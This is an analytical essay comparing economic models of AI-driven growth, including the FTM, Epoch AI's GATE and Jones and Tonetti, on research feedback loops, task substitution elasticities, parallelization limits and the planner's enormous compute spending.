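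### Feedback loops and networks of research

Forethought checks three feedback loops to see whether the return in each exceeds 1. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and other methods that make a model more capable on the same chips. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips.

Forethought estimates the chance of acceleration at about 50% if only the software loop is running, 65% for chip technology alone and 80% for chip production alone. It estimates about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three. These are rough judgments about what is technically possible, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

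Raw estimates of the return to software research measure how much less compute it takes to match old results. In a Forethought note, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden raise these estimates because research also produces new abilities, then lower them because developers have limited compute for experiments. Their central estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. For chip technology, they start with a return of about 5 and cut it to 3 because human thinking accounts for perhaps 60% of the research input. They double this to 6 because better chips also allow developers to train smarter AI, then reduce it to 4 because the easiest improvements come first. The doubling is a guess, but the return would remain above 1 without it.

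The loops also interact. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues apply their condition for explosive growth to a whole network of research sectors, in which progress in one sector can make research in others more productive. A sector that doesn't meet the condition on its own can therefore still take part in explosive growth.

A simplified case with two fields shows how. Suppose AI does a fraction *f* of the research tasks in each field, the tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and spending on chips stays constant. A 1% increase in effective compute raises a field's research input by *f*%, and eventually raises its efficiency by *f* times its research return. Since effective compute is the product of software and hardware efficiency, growth accelerates if:

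(f × return) for software + (f × return) for hardware > 1

If AI does all software research but only 5% of hardware research, the sum depends on the returns as follows:

| Software return | Hardware return | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 | 5.2 | 1.51 |
| 0.8 (chess) | 5.2 | 1.06 |
| 0.8 (chess) | 1.8 | 0.89 |
| 0.44 | 1.8 | 0.53 |

In the second row, automating software research isn't enough to accelerate growth by itself, but adding a little automation of hardware research is. With GATE's converted returns, growth doesn't accelerate at all. For a larger network of fields, the calculation uses a matrix of how strongly each field's progress feeds into research in every other field. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which replaces the sum in the example, exceeds 1.

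The simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues assumes that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere. Within six years, the economy reaches a singularity, a date at which the equations give infinite growth. Infinite growth is not a realistic expectation, since returns would fall as technology neared physical limits. The result still matters because the simulation assumes so little automation outside software.

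The date is also much less certain than whether growth accelerates. Both depend on the returns and on how much AI has automated, but the date also depends on how fast research is going when acceleration begins. In the two-field example, a 5% share helps only because the elasticity is 1. If research tasks are complements, the 95% that people still do will eventually limit hardware progress.

### Is GATE too cautious?

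GATE has no software loop of this kind, because its research input is money. A return of 1.25 therefore doesn't start an explosion in the model unless the research budget grows as fast as software efficiency. If the budget grew with world output at 3% a year, software progress would eventually slow from 70% a year to less than 4%.

In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to this part of the GATE model. When he ran the online version, its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median expectation. He thinks the assumptions effectively ignore superhuman performance, because AI systems in the model don't become faster or better researchers than people and can't find radically quicker ways to build chip factories. He also notes that the model has no separate category for compute used in research experiments, although he believes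 companies use more compute for research than for training or useful work.

Greenblatt credited GATE with a better account than earlier models of how companies turn AI revenue into more chip factories. He spent about three hours on the review, skipped or skimmed some sections, had trouble with the website, and couldn't tell which parameters were responsible for the difference. His median is also his own judgment, so disagreement with it doesn't show that GATE is wrong. The structural criticism is stronger, because no value a user chooses for λ or the research return makes the research input rise directly when AI improves.

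Epoch AI partly anticipated this. It defends using money as the input by arguing that the distinction between human and AI labor will matter less as automation proceeds. It also warns that GATE probably predicts poorly close to full automation and afterward, which is when Greenblatt expects superhuman AI research to matter most.

### Can a million AI researchers work at once?

The research equation has no limit on how many researchers can be useful at once. With λ at 0.4, a million times as many researchers would speed up progress about 250-fold, and a billion times as many would speed it up about 4,000-fold. The data come from a period when the number of researchers grew far more slowly.

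In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that the extrapolation is implausible. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and then repeat the process. A second team that invents the same thing also adds little, unlike a second factory that makes the same robot, which doubles output.

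Trammell proposes that useful research input is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them divide and combine their work, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual result holds. If it improves somewhat more slowly, a slower explosion is still possible. If it improves only fast enough to support steady progress, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

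With software's return of 1.25, progress accelerates only if the number of researchers who can usefully work together grows at least 80% as fast as software efficiency. With hardware's return of 5.2, that number needs to grow only 19% as fast as hardware efficiency. A modest coordination problem could therefore stop a software explosion while leaving a broader one possible.

Researchers can't get around the problem by running every possible experiment at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters has so many possible settings that light couldn't cross a device storing them all in the age of the universe. Real experiments also include steps that can't start until earlier ones finish, and extra chips don't shorten that wait.

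Trammell offers several good replies. AI researchers can share code and results instantly and don't need years of training, so replacing people with AI could cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. Each AI could also become more intelligent, which would speed up research without adding researchers. Copies of the same model currently tend to make the same mistakes, but developers may learn to make them more varied than a human team.

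He still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he argues that past growth rates can't establish this because they contain almost no information about the ceiling. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same task for a fixed period, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring when additional agents stop helping. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the ceiling rises.

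### Experiments need chips

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a pure software explosion the number of chips is fixed, so a thousand times as many researchers would have to share the same chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats this as one of two major obstacles, along with the months it can take to train each new generation of AI.

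The shortage also casts doubt on the software return. Erdil and colleagues point out that growth in computing power for experiments may have contributed to past software progress. An estimate that counts only researchers would then attribute that contribution to them. For chip research, Forethought corrects for other inputs by counting only the 60% share that it assigns to human thinking. The same correction would lower the software return from 1.25 to 0.75, below the threshold for acceleration. Because the 60% is an assumption about chip research, this only indicates how much could depend on the missing figure for software.

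Forethought replies that better algorithms have also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can perform more of them over time. This works if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. But if an idea has to be tested on something close to the largest model, and that model always uses most of the available chips, efficiency gains won't increase the number of tests. Forethought similarly replies that developers can shorten training runs as algorithms improve, though this uses some of the gains for speed instead of ability.

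### Estimating two exponents from one trend

Many of these disputes would be easier to settle with reliable values for λ and φ. But research spending and efficiency have both tended to rise smoothly, so researchers can estimate only the ratio of the exponents. A λ of 0.1 with a φ of 0.08 fits such data as well as 0.8 with 0.64. To estimate each exponent separately, researchers need periods when spending changed sharply and progress responded. Progress can also jump in ways that an equation with a steady flow of ideas would not predict, as it did for Stockfish in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks.

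It is often unclear what to count as research input. Erdil and colleagues note that for chess engines, one could count only the people who work on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count starts from almost nothing and can grow much faster than the broad one, which lowers the estimated return. Bloom and colleagues gave up on measuring research into cheaper lighting because they couldn't decide which of the many relevant inventions to include.

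Erdil and colleagues propose a basic test, which is that a measure of research input should predict progress better than assuming that research has no effect. They report that measures often fail this test. The data are too few and too noisy to show the effect of research, so a failure doesn't mean that research is useless. Statistical methods that start from prior beliefs can still produce an estimate, but with so little data, the estimate depends heavily on those beliefs.

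The uncertainty is far more serious for software than for hardware. Davidson's estimate of the return to hardware research could be four times too high, and the true return would still exceed 1. For software, the plausible range in Forethought's note runs from well below 1 to well above it, so it is unclear from existing data whether automated software research would accelerate without better or more chips.

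## How strongly unautomated tasks hold back output

Better chips and algorithms let AI do more kinds of tasks, and more of each, but the economic gain depends heavily on the tasks AI still can't do. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Someone still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

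Economists call this drag the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. Its strength in the models depends mainly on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and on whether people replaced by AI find other work. When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling, as in the earlier example with two tasks.

### Deriving the ceiling

In a CES production function, output raised to the power ρ is a sum of terms, one for each task. If markets are competitive, each term's share of the sum equals that task's share of total costs. Suppose AI does tasks that make up a share *s* of costs, and does them in unlimited quantity. Because ρ is negative, the terms for those tasks shrink to zero, and the sum falls to 1 − *s* of its old value. Raising the result to the power 1/ρ gives the effect on output:

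output after ÷ output before = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti write the ceiling in terms of cost shares because the fraction of all tasks that AI does is hard to observe. They use the share before automation, since companies spend very little on a task once AI does it in abundance. If that share, *s*, is small, the maximum gain in output is roughly *s* × σ/(1−σ). When σ is 0.5, an unlimited supply of something raises output by a percentage about equal to its share of costs. As σ approaches 1, the ceiling rises without limit.

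This version holds the other tasks fixed. Davidson instead assumes that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If people initially did all the tasks in equal amounts, this move raises output by a further factor of 1/(1 − *s*), so the exponent increases by one, to 1/(1−σ).

### One example in three models

The table applies Davidson's version of the formula to the elasticities in three models. Each entry is the highest possible output, as a multiple of output before automation, assuming tasks have equal weight and displaced workers move.

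| Tasks AI does without limit | FTM (ρ = −0.5, σ = 0.67) | GATE (ρ = −0.65, σ = 0.61) | Jones and Tonetti (σ = 0.3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 8.0 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| 75% | 64 | 34 | 7.2 |
| 95% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 72 |

If AI only keeps pace with people on the automated tasks, σ makes no difference, and automating half of all tasks doubles output in every column. The models differ in what further AI labor adds. If half of all tasks are automated and AI does 10 times as much of each as people used to, output rises 3.8-fold in the first column, 3.7-fold in the second and 2.7-fold in the third. If AI does 100 times as much, the figures are 6.1, 5.2 and 2.7. At σ = 0.3, output has practically reached its ceiling when AI does 10 times as much, so there is little reason to pay for more AI labor. With Davidson's value, a company could add AI workers well past that point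 and still see a return.

The gap between the columns widens as automation proceeds. Jones and Tonetti consider a future in which AI never learns to do 5% of tasks. They suggest that running a kindergarten classroom or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night may remain human work for decades. With 5% of tasks never automated, the FTM's elasticity gives a ceiling more than 100 times as high as theirs.

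None of these multiples includes capital. In *GATE*, the 5.8 applies to the combined quantity of labor tasks, which Epoch AI then combines with physical capital, so output rises only 3.1-fold until the economy has built more capital. The full FTM also needs more capital to reach 8, because machinery limits its output.

### Automating software, or a third of the economy

Jones and Tonetti apply their formula to software, which accounts for about 2% of American output. If AI took over everything software now does and did it with infinite productivity, output would rise by 0.7% with σ at 0.25, by 2% at 0.5 and by 6% at 0.75. The 2% share is based on the publishing industry, which includes software companies, so it leaves out programmers who work for banks or car makers. Even if the share were 6%, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be less than 3%.

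This calculation covers only the direct benefit of abundant software. Abundant software could also help researchers design better chips or help AI take over other kinds of work, but the formula holds those effects fixed. The result is evidence against the idea that a very productive software industry would transform the economy by itself, but it doesn't account for the research feedback loops in the FTM and GATE.

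Their second case is much larger. Workers receive about two-thirds of output, and Jones and Tonetti suppose AI does half of that work, or a third of the economy, with infinite productivity. They report that output rises by 18% when σ is 0.3 (the formula gives 19%) and by 50% when σ is 0.5.

Those gains look small partly because half of the workforce is displaced and stays idle. Elsewhere in the same paper, displaced workers move to other tasks, and the equation for labor productivity has Davidson's larger exponent. If displaced workers moved to the remaining human tasks in this case too, output would rise by 48% at σ = 0.3 and double at σ = 0.5.

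GATE can represent the same event, with AI doing half of all human work in unlimited quantity and no new capital. Starting from Jones and Tonetti's figure and changing one assumption at a time leads to GATE's:

| Assumption changed | Output, as a multiple of the starting level |
| --- | --- |
| None (Jones and Tonetti, σ = 0.3) | 1.2 |
| σ raised to GATE's 0.61 | 1.9 |
| Displaced workers move to other tasks | 2.5 |
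| Capital combines with labor as in GATE | 3.1 |

The change in σ matters most. The last step matters because Jones and Tonetti treat the tasks that machines do as weak links too, with the same σ of 0.3. GATE combines capital and labor in a Cobb-Douglas function, which has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, so a shortage of machines holds back output less in GATE.

### Where the elasticities come from

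Epoch AI's calibration notes in *GATE* cite a long-run elasticity of 0.45 to 0.87 "for the aggregate economy". Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, derived that range from 2,419 estimates in 77 studies. The range describes how easily capital and labor replace each other, but GATE uses it for how easily one labor task can substitute for another.

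Jones and Tonetti argue that estimates of substitution between capital and labor are an upper bound on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, companies economize on the tasks that people do and also hand some of those tasks over to machines. The capital-labor estimates include both responses, whereas σ covers only the first. By this argument, Epoch AI's range is too high for substitution between tasks, and GATE's ceilings are also too high.

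The argument depends on human and machine tasks all entering a single CES function. In GATE, labor tasks combine with one another first and with capital afterward, so an estimate of how easily capital replaces labor does not constrain how easily labor tasks replace one another. Accountants might replace plumbers more or less easily than machines replace either. The published range therefore applies to GATE only by analogy, and could be too high or too low.

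Epoch AI also used the source inconsistently. The range describes the elasticity between capital and labor, but Epoch AI applied it to labor tasks. For capital and labor, GATE uses a Cobb-Douglas function, which Knoblach and colleagues reject throughout their analysis and whose elasticity of 1 is outside the range. An elasticity below 1 between capital and labor would make a shortage of capital hold back output more.

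The ceiling on output also depends on how the range is averaged. Epoch AI converted both ends of the elasticity range to ρ, which gives −1.22 and −0.15, and took the midpoint. That is −0.69, although the paper gives it as about −0.65. With half of all tasks automated, the ceiling is 5.5 at −0.69 and 5.8 at −0.65. If Epoch AI had averaged the elasticities themselves, the ceiling would have been 7.7. At the two ends of the range, it is 3.5 and about 200. An elasticity range that looks fairly narrow gives a very wide range of ceilings because the exponent 1/(1−σ) rises steeply as σ nears 1.

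Jones and Tonetti cite another large review of capital-labor studies for their value of 0.3. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. They concluded that the average would be 0.3 without publication bias, comparisons between countries, and methods that ignore how companies choose their capital. Jones and Tonetti also cite newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. If these figures are upper bounds, a σ of 0.3 between tasks is reasonable, though choosing it still means judging how far the true value lies below the bound, but if the bound is 0.3, the true value should be lower.

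Davidson's value of ρ, −0.5, corresponds to a σ of 0.67. Davidson describes his own evidence on these bottlenecks as only "weakly-relevant".

### What computers and past growth suggest

Jones and Tonetti offer evidence that σ is below 1. Computing power has become vastly more abundant, but computers' share of income in American business, after rising from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, has fallen to 3.0%. If σ were above 1, the greater abundance would have raised the share.

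The decline doesn't show how far below 1 the elasticity is. If nobody had found new uses for computers, every tenfold increase in computing relative to output would have cut the share by more than 99% at σ = 0.3 and by 78% at GATE's value. The share has fallen only about 30% since 2000, so new uses must have offset most of the effect in either case, and nobody has measured them well enough to tell the two values apart.

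Jones and Tonetti's growth accounting provides another check on σ. To estimate how quickly businesses had automated, they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines did in each decade. The higher σ is, the more a given amount of automation should have raised productivity, and the less growth remains for other causes to explain. Workers' own improvement and general advances together would have contributed at most −0.1% a year to American productivity growth after 1950 if σ were 0.3, and at most −0.9% if it were 0.5.

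People and organizations are unlikely to have become steadily less productive for 70 years, so the result favors a low σ. But it depends on ChatGPT's judgments. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the limit at σ = 0.3 rises from −0.1% to 1.1%, which leaves room for a higher σ.

### Direct evidence on tasks

Very few researchers have measured substitution between tasks directly. Humlum, an economist studying industrial robots, estimated it from records that link Danish companies to their employees between 1995 and 2015. The records show each worker's occupation in unusual detail, so Humlum could group workers by type of work, such as production or engineering.

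Simply comparing wages and hiring would be misleading, because a company that becomes more productive may both hire more people and pay them more. Humlum's method relies on the fact that a company can't foresee some changes in its own productivity. This year's unforeseen change should be unrelated to last year's wages and staffing, so those earlier figures can help separate the effect of wages from that of productivity.

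The resulting elasticity is 0.49. Humlum knew of no earlier estimate of this kind. With half of all tasks automated, it implies a ceiling of 3.9, between the 2.7 from Jones and Tonetti's value and GATE's 5.8. Humlum's estimate is the most relevant one available for these models, though it comes from one small country before modern AI. It also measures substitution between broad occupations within a company. The elasticity could be higher for the whole economy, because customers can switch to other companies and products when one kind of work becomes expensive. But tasks within a single job may be much harder to substitute for each other, which would make it lower.

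Not all the evidence suggests that tasks are complements. Regressions across several countries, based on matching patents to task descriptions, have put the elasticity of substitution between tasks above 1. If that is right, unautomated tasks don't impose a ceiling on output.

### Are Baumol effects overrated?

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) argue from GATE's simulations that, with the default settings, world output may grow by more than 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. In the simulations, growth above 30% a year requires AI that can do about 50 to 70% of tasks. Both results surprised Potlogea and Ho, who had expected the remaining tasks to hold the economy back more.

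A growth rate of 20% is compatible with the ceiling, because the ceiling limits the level of output. GATE starts with 10% of tasks automated. If AI already does those tasks in abundance, raising the automated share to 30% lifts the ceiling on the combined quantity of labor tasks by a factor of (0.9/0.7)^2.54, or about 1.9. Output could then grow by 20% a year for about three and a half years before reaching the new ceiling, or for a little over two years without new capital. After that, growth from automation would stop unless AI learned to do more tasks.

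The growth rate therefore depends on how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks. With GATE's elasticity, once AI labor is abundant in the automated tasks, growth of 20% a year requires AI to take over 7% of the remaining tasks each year if capital grows as fast as output, or 10% if capital stays fixed. Growth can temporarily be faster while AI is still becoming abundant in tasks it has already taken over. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses have automated about 1.7% of their remaining human tasks each year since 1950, so GATE's result requires automation roughly four to six times as fast.

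GATE's inputs easily produce that pace. When AI can do 30% of tasks, automating 7 to 10% of the rest means automating another 5 to 7% of all tasks, which takes between a third and a half of an order of magnitude more effective compute. Training compute alone has been growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

The following table keeps the pace of automation that gives 20% growth with GATE's default settings, and changes only σ and whether displaced workers move:

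| Substitution between tasks | Growth if workers move | Growth if workers stay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GATE's default (ρ = −0.65, σ = 0.61) | 20% | 12% |
| Jones and Tonetti's value (σ = 0.3) | 11% | 3% |
| GATE's lower limit (ρ = −5, σ = 0.17) | 9% | 1.4% |

At the same pace of automation, Baumol effects can reduce growth from 20% a year to about the world economy's current rate. They look weak in GATE's default run because automation is fast, σ is fairly high and everyone AI replaces moves immediately to other useful work. *GATE* describes that last assumption as relatively aggressive and the opposite one, in which nobody moves, as extremely conservative.

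Potlogea and Ho tested the conservative assumption by running GATE with no movement of workers, investors who are unsure how much AI can automate, and developers who capture only part of the benefit of their research. Output still grew by 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and growth became explosive near full automation. This is good evidence that the acceleration doesn't depend on workers finding new jobs, but they kept ρ at its default value. They also state that much stronger bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration, but the appendix they cite explains how Epoch AI chose ρ and doesn't show any runs with stronger bottlenecks.

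The default forecast has world output growing by 23% in 2027, which they themselves call far too aggressive to be plausible.

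## How much the models spend on compute

GATE's prediction of 23% growth in 2027 also depends on enormous spending in the preceding years. Actual spending has grown faster than the FTM's preset rates allow, but is still a tiny fraction of what GATE's planner would choose.

### Spending rules in the FTM

In the FTM, the world "wakes up" when AI could readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. Davidson estimates that people earn about half of world output, or $50 trillion a year, so 6% of their work is worth about $3 trillion. Before the wake-up, the labor and equipment in hardware research grow by about 4% a year and the labor in software research by about 20%. Afterward, these rates rise to 17% and 25%. World spending on chips then doubles every three years, and the largest training run takes up a rapidly growing share of those chips. Davidson caps hardware research and the largest training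 run at about 1% of world output each.

Davidson chose these rates partly by looking at other industries that faced a sudden surge in demand. For chips, he considered recent growth in semiconductor sales, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the wartime expansion of munitions production. For research, he looked at American spending on defense and space after the Second World War. His rate for the training run's share of chips is unclear. He describes the share as tripling each year, but also gives its growth rate as 72%, which is closer to doubling. A tenfold increase takes about two years at the faster rate and three at the slower one.

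The wake-up affects research slowly, because progress in the FTM depends on cumulative research spending. If growth in annual hardware research spending jumps from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach 10% growth.

### How GATE's planner values the future

GATE's planner maximizes this sum over all future years *t*:

e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person and n is population growth, which Epoch AI sets at 0.25% a year. The discount rate β is 5%, so the same well-being counts for about 5% less with each year of delay. *GATE* takes this value from the 3–7% range that governments of developed countries tend to use.

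The remaining parameter, η, is called risk aversion, though in a model without uncertainty it controls how much less an extra dollar matters to someone richer. Epoch AI set the default to 1.45. It started from about 1.7, the value implied by a review of 2,735 estimates of how readily people shift consumption over time, and lowered it because people in richer countries do so more readily.

Both parameters limit how much the planner will invest in future growth. An extra $50 trillion of consumption ten years from now is worth about $30 trillion today if people are no richer by then, but only about $4 trillion if they are four times as rich. Rapid growth gives the planner a reason to consume more now, which only very large gains from AI can outweigh.

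The program searches for the best plan by starting with a guess for every year's spending and repeatedly adjusting the whole plan in whatever direction raises the total. It typically plans 160 years ahead and reports the first 80. The search can go wrong, so Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change a setting slightly and see whether the result changes sharply.

### The cost of expanding quickly

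The planner can't buy unlimited chips at today's price. Adjustment costs raise the price as the stock of chips grows faster:

spending = V/(χa) × [(1 + ax)^χ − 1]

V is the value of the existing chips at the ordinary price, and x is the year's purchases as a multiple of the existing stock. The exponent χ is 4, and the timescale a is 2 years. Ordinary capital follows the same equation with an exponent of 2 and a timescale of 1 year. The table shows the share of spending that goes to adjustment costs.

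| Annual spending, as a multiple of the existing stock's value | Lost on ordinary capital | Lost on chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27% | 63% |
| 10 | 64% | 90% |
| 100 | 87% | 98% |

An example in Epoch AI's documentation matches the first row for ordinary capital, but gives the loss as around 70%. The equation gives a loss of 27%, with 73% of the money becoming new capital, so Epoch AI seems to have confused the share lost with the share kept.

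The timescale comes from John VerWey's study of 635 chip-factory projects between 1990 and 2020. Factories took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. This is good evidence about delays, but GATE turns the delay into a cost, so in the model enough money can always buy more chips in the same year. Epoch AI chose an exponent of 4, from a range of 3 to 5, without data to support it. Its reason was that chip production relies on specialized equipment and materials that are harder to scale up than ordinary capital.

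Epoch AI also assumes that chips lose 30% of their capacity a year, compared with 6.5% for ordinary capital. It bases the chip figure on failures among the 18,688 graphics processors in the Titan supercomputer between 2012 and 2019.

### Training AI or running it

Training compute produces a model that can run in any number of copies, but the compute used to run those copies produces only that year's work. In GATE, more training compute raises the share of tasks AI can do and reduces the compute needed to do hard tasks. If AI can do a task only by thinking for longer, a tenfold increase in training compute cuts the compute needed to do it by up to a factor of 100.

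Both benefits of training eventually run out. AI can do every task once the training run reaches 10^34 FLOP, because longer thinking makes up for the last 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute. A digital worker on the hardest task then needs 100,000 times the minimum running compute, so more training still helps by reducing that requirement. At 10^36.5 FLOP, every task needs only the minimum. More training would have no effect in the model, while the same compute could run more digital workers, so the planner stops training.

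Real developers would probably continue training AI. GATE has no tasks beyond human ability and no new kinds of work, and its AI never goes out of date. In their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) suggest that AI may need retraining as society changes.

They also object that GATE has a single training run for the whole world, whereas competing companies repeat much of each other's work. Benzell would divide the training figures by five, for five leading developers. This reduction of 0.7 orders of magnitude equals about one year of growth at the recent pace, so duplication delays automation only a little, though it wastes a lot of money.

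### A $25 trillion budget

Potlogea and Ho report that with *GATE*'s default settings, the planner's optimal AI investment for 2025 is about $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Epoch AI had put the figure at 20%, or nearly $20 trillion, when it launched *GATE* three months earlier, and had called that estimate unrealistic.

The world saves about 27% of its output, so AI would take nearly 90% of all saving. Ordinary capital in GATE is worth $450 trillion, and replacing what wears out costs about $29 trillion a year. While the planner built data centers, the world's stock of houses, factories and roads would shrink by almost 6% a year unless people consumed much less.

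Actual spending is far lower. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta reported total capital spending of about $400 billion for 2025, and their plans in early 2026 totaled roughly $650 billion. These figures include some warehouses and ordinary computing and leave out other companies, so they only roughly measure investment in AI.

| | Annual spending | Approximate share of world output |
| --- | --- | --- |
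| Major AI companies, 2024 (Epoch AI's rough figure) | $0.2 trillion | 0.2% |
| Four large companies, 2025 | $0.4 trillion | 0.4% |
| The same four, early plans for 2026 | $0.65 trillion | 0.6% |
| GATE with research wedge and investor uncertainty, 2025 | $16 trillion | 15% |
| GATE default, 2025 | $25 trillion | 24% |

GATE's default spending on compute is about 60 times actual spending in 2025. The FTM, by contrast, assumes spending growth that is too slow. Actual spending roughly tripled in two years, which would take between four and five years at the rate Davidson assumes after the wake-up, when AI can do $3 trillion worth of work. Investors evidently began increasing their spending quickly before AI reached that point.

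The adjustment costs make GATE's figure even stranger. Epoch AI starts with 10^28 FLOP a year of computing, worth about $10 billion at the chip price it assumes. By the equation above, spending $200 billion in a year adds 1.3 times the existing stock, and spending $25 trillion adds 5.4 times. The planner spends 125 times as much to get about four times as many chips. The last chip costs about 1,700 times the ordinary price, or $50 million for an H100.

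Even with spending of $200 billion, the last chip in GATE would cost 45 times the ordinary price, or about $1.4 million for an H100. Companies spent about $200 billion in 2024 and paid far less than that per chip, so GATE's adjustment costs are inconsistent with its starting stock. Correcting this wouldn't necessarily reduce the planner's spending, because cheaper expansion would also make investment more attractive.

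Heavy early spending on chips explains why growth takes off so early in the default run. If most of the money goes to chips, the stock of chips grows about sixfold in the first year. A fifth of that stock, with the maximum thinking time, is enough to cross GATE's automation threshold the following year.

### Why investors spend so much less

If all the money goes to chips, the adjustment-cost equation implies that the planner would spend $400 billion instead of $25 trillion only if one more chip were worth about a twentieth as much as in the default run. An explanation of the lower spending has to account for a difference that large.

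**Uncaptured benefits.** A company that improves AI can't charge for everything its competitors and customers gain. GATE's optional research wedge represents this loss, and Potlogea and Ho found that setting it to 10 barely changed investment in 2025. But the wedge is much weaker than it sounds. The planner sees only a tenth of its research spending, and progress depends on that spending raised to the power of 0.14, so the perceived gain from another dollar falls by only 28%. If companies really captured a tenth of the benefit, it would fall by 90%. (The formula printed in *GATE* leaves out a factor, and taken literally it would raise the perceived gain.)

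The wedge also leaves out training compute, even though competitors can learn from a trained model as they can from published research. Potlogea and Ho's test therefore doesn't rule out uncaptured benefits as a major reason for low investment.

Potlogea and Ho then assumed that investors are uncertain about how much AI can do, seeing a 50% chance that it can never do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it can do all of them. With the wedge also applied, investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. This is equivalent to cutting the value of an additional chip by about 30%, far short of the 95% needed.

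These investors are still unusually confident. They know exactly how much compute each additional task requires, though Epoch AI's own range for the training requirement spans a factor of 100 million. Once AI passes 30% of tasks, they become certain that it can do the rest. Real investors don't know what automating physical work will cost, and they may dislike bets whose odds they can't estimate.

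Investors may expect governments to restrict AI or to tax unusually high profits. This would explain the gap alone only if they expected to lose about 95% of their returns. A smaller loss could still matter when combined with other doubts. For example, if investors see a one-in-five chance of full automation and expect to keep a quarter of the resulting gains, their expected payoff falls by 95%.

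**Market power.** A company that controlled the best AI might limit its use. Tasks in GATE are complements, so customers spend a smaller share of their money on automated work as it becomes cheaper. The company could earn more by charging slightly less than a human worker's wage and running fewer copies of the AI, which would take fewer chips. This works only if no competitor undercuts its price.

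Benzell points out that a race between companies can also lead them to invest too much in total and to duplicate work. Fradkin guesses that the benefits companies don't capture matter more, as they have with earlier technologies that spread through the whole economy. *GATE* can't be used to tell which effect is larger, because it doesn't model companies.

GATE assumes that enough compute will automate every task, including physical ones, without robots, and its planner invests with full knowledge of this. Epoch AI cited the lack of robots when it called the 20% figure unrealistic. Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. If much of the economy will require new machines that take decades to build, a chip bought in 2025 is worth much less than GATE implies, and investors aren't making a mistake by spending less than the planner does.

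### What interest rates and share prices suggest

GATE doesn't calculate interest rates, but its objective implies what people would demand in return for saving:

required return = β + η × growth in consumption per person

With the default values, the required return is about 8% if consumption per person grows by 2% a year and 34% if it grows by 20%. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, so interest rates should rise well before the growth begins. In a paper that Benzell and Fradkin recommend, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish use this reasoning to argue that low interest rates are evidence against transformative AI arriving soon.

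Ten-year American government bonds paid about 2% above inflation in 2025. GATE's rule gives a required return of 5% even with no growth, so the levels aren't comparable, but changes in the required return are still useful. Under the rule, a 10% chance of a decade of 20% growth should add about one percentage point to the ten-year rate, and a 50% chance should add about six. Rates around 2% could therefore be consistent with a small chance of explosive growth, but they are hard to reconcile with the certainty that GATE assumes.

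Interest rates also help distinguish between the explanations. If investors expected enormous growth, interest rates would rise even if doubts about AI companies' ability to profit from it reduced spending on chips. Low rates suggest that most investors don't expect the growth, which points to uncertainty or a mistaken model.

This evidence has weaknesses. Benzell emphasizes that full automation would shift income from workers to the owners of capital. If the owners save more of it than workers would, interest rates would rise less. Bond investors can also be wrong. Potlogea and Ho's possible reasons for low investment include conformism and a tendency to assume that life will continue as normal, and either could affect bond prices too.

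Share prices are less informative because they reflect only the profits that companies expect to keep. A company that earned a steady 1% of the world's $50 trillion in labor income would be worth about $10 trillion at a 5% return. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reached a market value of $5 trillion in October 2025. Investors clearly expected a large AI industry, but that value is consistent with either a modest effect on the economy or a huge one whose benefits go mostly to customers.

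### Should a planner make the decision?

Benzell mainly objects to GATE because one imaginary household makes every decision. Countries disagree about how much to invest and where, people save differently at different ages, and governments can change national saving by running deficits. He had told one of GATE's developers a year earlier to let users set the saving rate. Fradkin is less troubled because many useful economic models rely on the same simplification.

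A fixed saving rate would make GATE easier to understand but wouldn't remove the anomaly. If the world saved its usual 27% of output, a planner with perfect foresight could still put almost all of those savings into AI. The anomaly comes mostly from how the planner divides investment between AI and everything else, which depends on what the planner expects AI to do.

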